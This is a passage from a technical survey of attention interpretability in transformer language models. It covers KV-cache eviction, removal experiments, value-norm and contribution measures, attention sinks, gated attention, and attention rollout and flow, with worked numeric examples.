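Discarding half of what the models had stored, based on attention alone, lowered both models' scores by only about one to two points. Some of that success has little to do with the attention weights, since LLaMA2 still averaged 30.0 when it kept just the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Choosing by total attention avoided about two thirds of the loss that this simpler rule caused. This is fairly good evidence that tokens that receive little attention tend to have little influence.

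Including the size of the value vector improved performance on 12 to 14 of the 16 tasks, depending on the model and the attention score. The average gain was at most about 1.5 points, but some tasks gained much more. On one task, Vicuna's score fell from 86.5 to 79.1 when selection used only total attention, and returned to 86.6 when selection also used value sizes.

Later papers differ on whether this correction is necessary. *AhaKV* (2025) and *SelKV* (2026) include the size of the value vector. *KVCompose* (2025) found that value vectors can differ in size by a factor of nearly 100, but still judged attention alone to be a reliable score for its own method. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) instead estimates how much each deletion would change the model's output probabilities.

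These tests are more informative about low weights than about high ones. If a model does well after losing the half of its tokens that received the least attention, those tokens were mostly unnecessary for the task, but many of the tokens it kept may have been unnecessary too. Like the steering experiments, a benchmark covers only some of the uses of a content that matter for a claim about access.

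Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, warn that discarding tokens by attention score may remove useful information. They raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in small models and found no net benefit. Yet in one of them, OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions with line breaks generally did more harm than replacing the same number of content words, at least when the replacements covered 30 or more tokens before the word to be predicted. This suggests that the prepositions mattered, even though extra attention to them did not help. But the average weights rose only slightly, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, and the researchers did not discard any tokens. Their warning is reasonable, but the direct tests by Guo and colleagues are stronger evidence.

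### Why removal can mislead

Removing a position also gives its share of attention to the others, and the two changes can have quite different effects. *WISH* (2026) separates them in an approximation for the fall in an output score when a head can no longer attend to a set of positions *R*:

$$\Delta\approx\sum_{j\in R}\alpha_j\,(G_j-\bar G)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position *j*, $G_j$ is the sensitivity of the score to that weight, and $\bar G$ is the attention-weighted average of $G_j$ over the remaining positions. The first term measures the effect on the score of removing attention from *R*, and the second measures the effect of increasing attention to the other positions.

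The second effect can be large even when the removed position contributed almost nothing, as in the film review whose most attended word added nothing to the score. This is especially a problem with attention sinks, which are positions such as the first token that receive much of the attention but contribute little. Guo and colleagues found that sinks typically had value vectors close to zero. Their improved score would have discarded these tokens, so their method always keeps the first few. Removing a sink can seriously harm the model's performance, but that isn't evidence that the sink's content influenced anything.

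Later layers may also compensate for what is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's predicted word. They then replaced that output with outputs from other prompts and let the rest of the network respond. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers normally build on earlier ones.

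Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than usual. Some late feed-forward networks, which normally reduce the score of the most likely word, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if a layer had contributed 2.0, removing it would lower the final score by only 0.6. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout did not cause the compensation.

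Removing a component can therefore have a small effect even if that component had a large influence in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues suggest that other components are more likely to compensate when the removed component is more important. If another attention layer compensates, it may have had access to the same content, or it may only have restored the score by other means. A feed-forward network can also restore the score by suppressing a word less, without supplying the missing content.

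Removal can also have too large an effect by putting the network into a state it never enters in normal use. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights partly because an unusually small output could have disrupted the later layers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* recommends replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero, although this only partly solves the problem. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a knockout that still lets each position attend to itself and to the first token, where many heads place their attention anyway.

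Checking the model's ordinary performance helps to detect such damage. When Khan and colleagues disabled the 80 heads that did most to make Laya follow names, its accuracy with the original names fell from 90.3% to 41.9%, so they had clearly disrupted more than the reading of names. Blocking attention to names in four layers left that accuracy almost unchanged, so the large effect of this block on the mismatched questions is much more convincing.

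Researchers can also replace one content with another and predict what the new answer should be. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, gave the model sequences of numbers in which the differences between neighbours eventually repeated. To continue a sequence, the model had to find the right earlier difference and add it to the last number. The researchers took the internal vectors from one position at a time and inserted them into a run on a sequence in which every number was 100. They also copied the queries of the last token, so that its heads would attend to the right position. From about layer 14 onwards, vectors from the position that held the needed difference made the model more likely to answer with 100 plus that difference. If the difference was 7, for example, the probability of 107 rose, even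 though the sequence of 100s contained no difference of 7.

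## Measures that count what was carried

An attention head's output is a sum with one term for each position, so researchers can record an ordinary run of the model and calculate how much each position contributed. They don't have to remove an item, which takes a separate run and may cause the rest of the network to compensate or break down. The measures in this section calculate these contributions one layer at a time. They include factors that the attention weight leaves out, but they don't track what happens to the result in later layers.

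### The length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. They took the value vector after the output matrix has converted it, since that is what the model adds to the residual stream. If $f(x_j)$ is the converted vector at position *j*, the measure is

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\|$$

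Guo and colleagues later used much the same product to choose which stored tokens to keep.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages, yet changing the marker's weights made little difference to BERT's predictions. This is partly because the separator's vector tended to be shorter when it received more weight (rank correlation −0.69), so the product of weight and length stayed small. The correlation was weaker for the marker that opens the text (−0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25), and almost absent for all other tokens (−0.06).

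For ordinary words, then, a high weight doesn't usually go with a short vector. The lengths still vary enough to matter, with a standard deviation in an average head of 22% of the mean. Rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), a pattern that a heat map of weights would miss because a word's rarity was almost unrelated to its weight (0.06). BERT apparently reduces the contribution of words like "the" by shortening their vectors, even though the heads still attend to them.

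The second test used a system that translates German into English. Some of its heads read the German sentence as it writes the English one, and researchers had used their weights to guess which German word each English word corresponds to. Kobayashi and colleagues compared guesses based on the weights and on the products with alignments made by people, using an error rate that is 0 for perfect agreement. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8, and choosing the one with the largest product gave 25.0. Both rates come from pairing the German word with the English word the system had just taken in. When it was paired with the word the system was about to write, the error rate was 47.7 using weights and 41.4 using products. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0.

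The translation result is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem. Human alignments record which words correspond in meaning, so agreement with them tests whether an explanation is plausible. A translation system could get a word's information from a neighbouring word that already carries it, and a faithful measure would then disagree with the human alignment. The improvement does show that some of the apparent noise in the weights came from positions that contributed little, such as the end-of-sentence marker.

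### The vector that was already there

The product still leaves out the vector to which the head's output is added. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the calculation to the whole attention part of a layer. BERT adds the heads' outputs to the vector already at the position, then normalises the sum by subtracting the mean of its numbers, dividing by their standard deviation and rescaling each number by a learned factor. Once the mean and standard deviation are known, the result also splits exactly into one term per position.

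The researchers could therefore compare the length of the part that came from other positions with the length of the part that came from the position itself. The table gives the average share from other positions.

| What the calculation counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, plus the vector already there | 22.3% | 19.6% |
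| The same, plus normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

After a single layer, less than a fifth of the content at a position comes from other positions when the whole calculation is counted, though almost all of it would appear to if only the attention weights were counted. This may be one reason why Hassid and colleagues could replace BERT's attention weights with fixed averages with a fairly small loss in performance. It also fits Brunner and colleagues' finding that most tokens are still identifiable in BERT's last layer.

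BERT may be an extreme case. Most words in the test passages were visible to it, so at those positions it may have had little to do beyond preserving the word. Its middle and later layers drew more on other positions when it had to predict a hidden word. The share from other positions was also higher in small models, at 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the largest. A model that predicts the next word never has that word in its input, and LLaMA models normalise the vector before attention instead of after it, so the percentages may not apply to them.

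A content can make up a small share of a vector and still have a large influence. If a head adds the plurality of "plates" to a long vector that is mostly about "cupboard", the vector's length may change very little, but a later layer that reads the direction for plurality can still detect it. Length measures how much arrived in total, and a content that decides between "are" and "is" might be a small part of that total.

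### Adding direction

Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and a measure based on length counts both as large contributions. The contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone correct for this by including the angle between each value vector and the output:

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\;\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\;\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the output matrix, and $o_i$ is the output. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions always sum to 1, like attention weights, but a position's contribution is negative when its cosine is negative.

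Suppose that a head reads three positions with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Position | Weight | Value vector | Weight × vector | Weight × length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.2 | (2, 1) | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.1 | (2, −1) | (0.20, −0.10) | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Total | 1.0 | | (0.67, 0.10) | | 1.00 |

For B, the vector's length is 2.24, the output's length is 0.68 and the cosine is 0.95, so the contribution is 0.2 × 2.24 ÷ 0.68 × 0.95, or about 0.63. Position A contributes the least, although it has by far the most weight.

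Length alone would have ranked the three positions the same way. Direction matters if C's vector is (−2, −1) instead. The vector's length is unchanged, so C's product is still 0.22, but C now cancels half of what B supplies. The output shrinks to (0.27, 0.10), and the contributions become 0.23 for A, 1.54 for B and −0.77 for C.

The formula can use the output of one head or of the whole layer. If it uses one head's output, the contributions sum to 1 even when that head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If it uses the layer's output, the contributions sum to 1 across all heads and positions, so a head that adds almost nothing gets a small total. Cunningham and Muça Cirone used the layer version in their tests.

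In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained only 5.5% of the variation in contributions over all tokens on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Leaving out the first token raised this to 44.9%, and multiplying the weight by the cosine raised it to 83.4%. Multiplying by relative length instead gave 57.9%. Results were similar on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

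These percentages measure how well part of a formula approximates the whole. Weight, length and cosine together would explain 100% by definition, so the percentages aren't evidence that contribution affects what the model does. They do show that the first token causes most of the mismatch, and that for other tokens the weight is a moderately good guide to what a head delivers.

### Whether contributions predict influence

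To test that, Cunningham and Muça Cirone scored every token in each head of four models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B) by its average contribution to the positions after it. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much this raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. They did the same with the lowest-scoring tokens. If the measure is good, perplexity should rise a lot when the top tokens are zeroed and only a little when the bottom ones are.

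Removing a position redistributes its attention weight to the other positions. Zeroing the token's value vector instead avoids this, at least within the layer.

On GSM8K, contribution weights did better than raw attention weights in both tests, for every model and every proportion of tokens removed. Multiplying weights by length gave intermediate results, and including direction gave the largest single improvement. The ranking was generally the same on FineWeb-Edu, with some deviation in DeepSeek-7B. The researchers also removed low-scoring tokens while LLaMA-3.1-8B answered benchmark questions, and its accuracy held up longest when they chose the tokens by contribution weight.

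Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded attention sinks from the main test because they considered these tokens to have no meaning of their own. They identified sinks as tokens whose value vectors point in almost exactly the same direction as the start-of-text marker's. When they included sinks, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the largest contributions did more gradual damage. Strictly by the test's criterion, where more damage from removing the top tokens means a better measure, the raw weights now had the advantage. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, also deteriorated early when the researchers removed its lowest-scoring tokens, because most of the measures had ranked some sinks as unimportant.

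The exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to find tokens whose content matters, but it limits the conclusion to those tokens. Contribution weights are the better guide to which meaningful tokens a model relies on, but they underrate tokens that affect the model in other ways.

Sharing a direction with the output also differs from influencing behaviour. In the three-position example, suppose that the first number of each vector represents crockery and the second represents plurality, with negative numbers for the singular. Position C contributes 0.27 of the output because it shares the output's strong signal for crockery, but it lowers the plurality total from 0.20 to 0.10. If a later layer uses only the second number to choose between "are" and "is", C makes "are" less likely.

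Yu and Ha (2026) also point out in *Warranted Attention* that a passage can resemble a question without supporting its answer. They added a learned gate that can reduce each item's contribution after attention has set its weight. In a model that picks out supporting passages for a question, the gate averaged 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for distractors. The passage ranking score improved only slightly, from 0.911 to 0.914 out of 1, so the ungated model must already have handled most of the irrelevant contributions.

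### Attention sinks

The first token of a text often receives more attention than all the others together. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that in LLaMA-3.1-8B its average weight was 0.708 and its average contribution 0.142. (Their table lists the same figures for a smaller LLaMA model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.) The pattern is stronger in larger models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the heads giving the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 made up 46% of all heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version.

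The first token can't carry information about the text that follows it. Language models prevent each position from attending to later ones, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never updates the first token with information from any other token. Many models also begin every text with the same marker, so the marker's value vector in a given head is the same whatever the text says and could not carry the information that a subject is plural.

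The first token's contribution is small mainly because its value vectors are short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that they were typically 5% to 30% as long as other tokens' value vectors in the same head, depending on the model. They also point slightly away from the rest. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average cosine between the first token's value vector and another token's was about −0.2, compared with about 0.2 between two other tokens. The first token's key vectors are also short, but *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that their angle to the queries is small enough to produce high attention scores.

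A sink therefore distorts the picture of attention as a competition. Entropy, which is 0 when one position has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out, averaged 1.21 in LLaMA-3.1-8B with the first token included and 2.61 without it. Much of the softmax's apparent selectivity came from weight on the first token, which carried little content. Among the remaining tokens, contributions were more concentrated than weights, with an entropy of 2.27, so the value vectors narrow the selection further after the softmax.

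Yet the weight on a sink still has an effect. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, rewrite the output of a head whose sink has a value vector of about zero as

$$o_i\approx(1-\alpha_{i,\text{sink}})\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}}\tilde\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ are the other weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The sink works like a volume control. Suppose that it takes 0.90 of the weight, "plates" takes 0.08 and "cupboard" 0.02. The head then delivers a mixture that is four fifths "plates", at a tenth of full strength. If the sink's share drops to 0.50 and the other two keep their proportions, the output becomes five times as large. The sink has contributed nothing in either case. Like the word in the film review that took weight from the others, it has influence without passing on any information about the text.

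A high weight on a sink is therefore good evidence that the head is doing little at that position. Barbero and colleagues describe a clear case in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change right after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

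### Why models learn to use sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and after many layers, or over a long text, the vectors could become too alike to be useful. A head that attends to the start marker mixes very little. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors at other positions changed. The change spread much further without the start marker.

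They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Sinks hardly formed in models trained on texts of 128 tokens and became common in those trained on longer texts, as the theory predicts. Models trained without a fixed marker turned whatever token came first into a sink, though a somewhat weaker one. But when a model had been trained with the marker always first, leaving it out removed the sink and raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. That jump supports the theory less strongly than the experiments on text length do, because the model had never been trained on text without the marker and might have failed for other reasons.

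*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar view of what sinks do. It argues that a softmax transformer needs a sink for tasks in which it must act on a trigger and otherwise do nothing, much like the apostrophe head. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sinks became steadily stronger as the size of each head grew from 8 numbers to 128, probably because a larger head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

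In all these accounts the sink's value vector is close to zero and has no effect of its own. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue instead that the sink actively suppresses information, because its value vector opposes those of the other tokens. A head gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens, and since their value vectors partly point the same way, their contributions add up. The sink cancels some of this sum. Suppose, for simplicity, that values are single numbers, that the other positions average to 1, and that the sink's value is −0.2. The output is 0 when the sink's weight is about 0.83, and −0.2 when the sink has all of the weight. In real heads the vectors are far from directly opposed, so cancellation is only partial, but the outputs were still smallest when the sink's weight was clearly below 1.

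Cunningham and Muça Cirone's main evidence comes from shrinking the sink's value vectors in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B while leaving the other vectors unchanged. Perplexity rose steadily as the sink's vectors shrank towards zero, whereas it should have changed little if those vectors had no effect. They also show that without the sink's vector, the weakest head outputs all fall within the range of directions that most other tokens' vectors occupy. This is weaker evidence, because an average of the remaining vectors could hardly point anywhere else.

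A similar experiment by Fu and colleagues helps show where the harm comes from. They set the first token's value vector to zero in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B and averaged the scores on nine benchmarks.

| First token's value vector | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.36 | 66.91 |
| Zero in every head | 64.10 | 65.90 |
| Zero only in heads that give it more than 0.75 on average | 70.38 | 67.09 |

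Zeroing the first token's vector in every head lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75.42 to 50.27. Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing every head negligible, which is hard to accept for this model. Zeroing the vector only in the heads with the strongest sinks caused no loss, so the damage must have depended on heads that attend to the first token less. In those heads, the vector may serve as a constant that the rest of the model came to depend on during training, like the fixed offsets that many networks add to their calculations.

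This makes active suppression doubtful as an explanation of the strongest sinks, where one would expect it to matter most. The comparison isn't decisive, since the two groups tested different models with different measures, and other sinks in Qwen3-8B could have taken over. Reversing the direction of the sink's value vector while keeping its length would distinguish suppression from dependence on a familiar constant. Under either explanation, the value vector supplies the same content for every text that begins with the same marker.

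### Sinks that do carry something

Some sinks are not at the first position and do pass on information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied image transformers, which do not block out later positions, so any part of the image can gather information from all the rest. In one such model, DINOv2, the sinks fell into two groups. One group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. The other, in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length, and the heads delivered nearly the same vector to every position, with mainly its strength varying.

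Interventions confirmed that the groups work differently. Setting the short vectors to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image, but replacing them with vectors of ordinary length disrupted it. Removing the contribution of sinks in the deeper layers did change the representation. Replacing one of these sinks' vectors with another sink's had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary position's, so part of what these sinks deliver may be the same for all of them.

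Fesser and colleagues call the second kind of sink a broadcast, and it is the closest thing in a single attention layer to the broadcast of workspace theories. But its recipients are positions in the same image, all updated by one head, while a workspace makes its contents available to processes that do different things. The interventions established influence on later states, but the researchers did not test whether several processes used the shared vector for different purposes. Heavy attention can mean that a head is idle or that it is sending one vector everywhere, and the length of the vector distinguishes the two cases where the weights look alike.

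Models that answer questions about images show the same ambiguity. In most of the families covered by *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), sinks within the image took 29% to 77% of the attention paid to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector. Dropping them from one model changed none of its answers. Some layers in Gemma-4 can't reach the sink at the start of the text. The image sinks there have value vectors of ordinary size, and the model depends on them. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that removing heads with similarly strong sinks could help a model in one case and harm it in another.

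### What gates change

If heads use sinks to output almost nothing, giving them another way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tried this by multiplying a head's output by gates between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the position it is updating. They trained language models with 15 billion parameters to compare several designs.

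| Design | Average attention to the first token | Average gate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | |
| Gate on the head's output | 4.8% | 0.12 |
| Gate on the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.65 |
| Gate on the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 0.34 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 0.22 |

Sinks almost disappeared only when the gate could close and could depend on the reading position. A gate on the value vectors depends on the position being read, so a head still needs a sink to be active at one reading position and inactive at the next. The fully gated model also predicted text better, with a perplexity of 5.76 compared with 6.03. These results support the view that sinks mostly switch heads off, but they don't establish whether the purpose is to prevent over-mixing or to cancel drift, since a closed gate would do both.

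Another design adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, so that a head can leave part of its attention unassigned. In a small model described in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), this reduced the first token's share of attention from 6.0% to 0.5%. It also increased the length of that token's value vectors from 0.42 to 0.99 times that of later tokens. The model had evidently learned to shorten those vectors so that it could put attention on the first token with little effect on the output.

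Fesser and colleagues found that gating in image models eliminated sinks with short vectors but increased the number of sinks that broadcast a shared vector.

Fu and colleagues list Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 among recent models with gates, and GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 among those with the extra term in the softmax. A gate adds another step between weight and contribution, even though these models' attention maps may look easier to read because less of the weight goes to the first token. If a head gives "plates" a weight of 0.9 and its gate is at 0.05, only 0.045 of the value vector gets through. Measuring contributions against the whole layer's output would reveal this, but measuring them against that head's own output would not, since a single gate shrinks every term equally and leaves their shares unchanged. Qiu and colleagues' best version has a separate gate for each number in the output,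 so two heads with the same attention weights could pass on different information about "plates", one that the word is plural and the other that it refers to crockery.

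## Measures that follow information through many layers

By layer 20, the vector at the position of "cupboard" also contains information that the nineteen earlier layers added from the rest of the sentence, perhaps including the plurality of "plates". A head's attention weight on that position therefore doesn't show by itself which input tokens the head drew on. To find out, researchers have to trace how every earlier layer changed the vector. Norm-based analysis and contribution weights cover one layer at a time, so researchers still have to combine the results across layers.

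### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing this from the attention weights alone. Both begin by averaging the weights of all the heads in a layer. The result is a table *W* with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it reads from. Because the layer also keeps the vector already at each position, Abnar and Zuidema mix this table half and half with the identity matrix *I*, which represents positions that read only from themselves:

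$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

*Attention rollout* treats each entry of *A* as the proportion of information that passes along one step. Multiplying the steps of a route gives the share that travels along it, as with Elhage and colleagues' virtual attention heads, and adding up all the routes gives a token's total. Multiplying the tables of all *L* layers does both at once:

$$R=A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

*Attention flow* treats the same entries as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and routes that use the same pipe have to share its capacity. A standard maximum-flow algorithm then finds the most that could pass from an input token to a late position.

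In a two-token example, token 2 attends to token 1 with a weight of 0.8 in layer 1 and 0.1 in layer 2. Token 1 can attend only to itself. Mixing with the identity matrix turns the 0.8 into 0.4 and the 0.1 into 0.05, so position 2 keeps 0.6 of its own vector in the first layer and 0.95 in the second. Information from token 1 can reach position 2 by two routes.

| Route from token 1 to position 2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
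|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at position 1, then moves | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Moves, then stays at position 2 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Total | | | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Most of token 1's information had already arrived in layer 1, so looking only at its weight of 0.1 in the last layer would understate how much it mattered.

Flow is never lower than rollout, because the amounts that rollout sends along each route would always fit through the pipes. Token 2 gets 0.57 from rollout and 0.60 from flow. The rollout shares sum to 1, while the flows sum to 1.05. Flow is also much slower to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text makes rollout take four times as long and flow sixteen times as long.

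### Tests on verbs, pronouns and film reviews

For their main test, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer, with six layers of eight heads, to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb should be singular or plural, as in the plates example. It was right 96% of the time. They then replaced each token in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these removal scores with the attention from the position that the classifier reads. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

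| Measure | Removal, layer 1 | Removal, layer 3 | Removal, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, tracing more than doubled the agreement with removal. But the raw weights of the first layer, where the classifier's position reads tokens that attention has not yet mixed, agreed with removal almost as well as a trace through all six layers. In this model, tracing may mostly have recovered information that was already in the first layer's weights.

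In one sentence that the model got wrong, both methods gave a high score to a plural noun that was not the subject of the missing verb. Replacing that noun with a singular one reversed the model's answer, which suggests that the methods had identified a word that influenced it.

For pronouns, Abnar and Zuidema gave two examples but no correlations. BERT predicted either "his" or "her" for the blank in "The author talked to Sara about ___ book" and "Mary convinced John of ___ love". Flow gave a higher score to the person who matched BERT's prediction in both sentences, while rollout did so only in the first. They also tested 100 film-review sentences on a smaller version of BERT, where tracing hardly helped. The last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

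### Flow as a fair division of credit

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) gave a theoretical reason to prefer attention flow. The Shapley value comes from game theory and is a way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. Two players who always make the same difference to the payoff get the same value, and a player who never makes a difference gets zero.

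This would be an advantage over removing one word at a time, which gives no credit to redundant words such as "dull" and "waste". Their Shapley values would be equal and above zero.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that raw attention weights and leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values except in degenerate cases, and that the same argument rules out attention rollout. They argued that attention flow can be a Shapley value if the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. Their proof assumes that flow through one token does not reduce the flow through others in the same layer.

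Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that tokens can affect each other's flow, because they may have to share a pipe further on. This happens even in the two-token example. Token 1 can send 0.45 on its own and token 2 can send 0.60, but together they can send only 1.00 because position 2 can take in no more. Token 1 therefore adds 0.45 if it joins first and 0.40 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.425, while its flow is 0.45. Metzger and colleagues repaired the result by calculating each token's flow separately and defining the payoff as the sum of these flows, here 1.05. Each flow is then a Shapley value, but they call the correspondence trivial, since the new payoff is defined from the flows themselves.

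Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow does not measure whether a prediction is correct, and suggest that it reflects the model's confidence. That suggestion is doubtful when the flow ends at a single position, as in Abnar and Zuidema's tests, because the capacities into that position always sum to 1. The total is therefore 1 however confident the model is. The Shapley result, even in its repaired form, concerns how the attention graph's capacity is divided, and a token could use a lot of capacity without affecting the answer.

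### How much stays in place

Rollout and flow both assume that half of each new vector comes from attention and half was already there. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated that in BERT, less than a fifth comes from other positions. The imbalance can be far greater in language models. Silva, de Domenico and colleagues (2024) found in *Pay Attention to What Matters* that the vector already at a position is typically about 100 times as long as the update from attention. In the two-token example, with the same attention weights, token 1's rollout share falls from 0.43 to 0.18 if attention supplies 20% of the vector instead of 50%, and to about 0.009 if it supplies 1%.

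Silva and colleagues showed that the error matters in practice. They put an instruction at the start of a prompt and varied the length of the text after it. As the text grew, rollout gave the instruction more importance, although the model became less likely to follow it. Their measure, *Influence*, weights the old vector and the update by their vector lengths, and it correlated positively with whether the model followed the instruction. But a short update vector can carry the content that decides an answer, so weighting by vector length corrects the error only roughly.

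Blocking attention to later positions creates another bias, toward earlier tokens. If a two-layer model without residual connections processes three tokens, and each position divides its attention evenly among itself and the earlier positions, rollout at the last position gives token 1 a share of 0.61, token 2 0.28 and token 3 0.11. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended correcting for it before applying their methods to models that block later positions.

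Attention sinks make rollout much more misleading. If every later position in LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the first token its average weight of about 0.7 in every layer, rollout would attribute 88% of the last position's vector to that token after five layers and more than 99.9% after all 32. Yet the first token contains no information about the text that follows it.

In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) multiplied across layers as rollout does, but replaced the attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that attention delivers. They also included the vector already at the position at its actual value. The table shows how well different versions agreed with gradient scores in BERT models trained for three tasks.

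| What rollout multiplies | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, half and half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, half and half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

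Measuring the residual share and vector lengths both helped a great deal, but including the first of the layer's two normalisation steps without the second ruined the result. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two steps have unusually large scaling factors in the same dimensions, with opposite effects, and suspect that these effects partly cancel. Adding part of the model's computation to a trace can therefore make the trace worse if it still omits another part that compensates.

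### Distance to the output

Gradient scores are themselves only one measure of importance, so high agreement with them is limited evidence. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, judged methods by removing tokens. They also objected to using lengths, because a few dimensions with huge values can dominate a vector's length, and because length ignores direction. Their method, ALTI, splits the output *y* of a layer's attention part into a piece $T_j$ for each position, and scores each piece by how close it is to the whole:

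$$c_j=\frac{\max(0,\;\|y\|_1-\|y-T_j\|_1)}{\sum_k\max(0,\;\|y\|_1-\|y-T_k\|_1)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the pieces are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), the output is (3, 1), which has a norm of 4. The pieces lie at distances of 1, 2 and 5 from the output, so their shares are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The third piece points away from the output and gets no share, whereas its contribution weight would be negative. ALTI then multiplies the tables of shares across layers, as rollout does.

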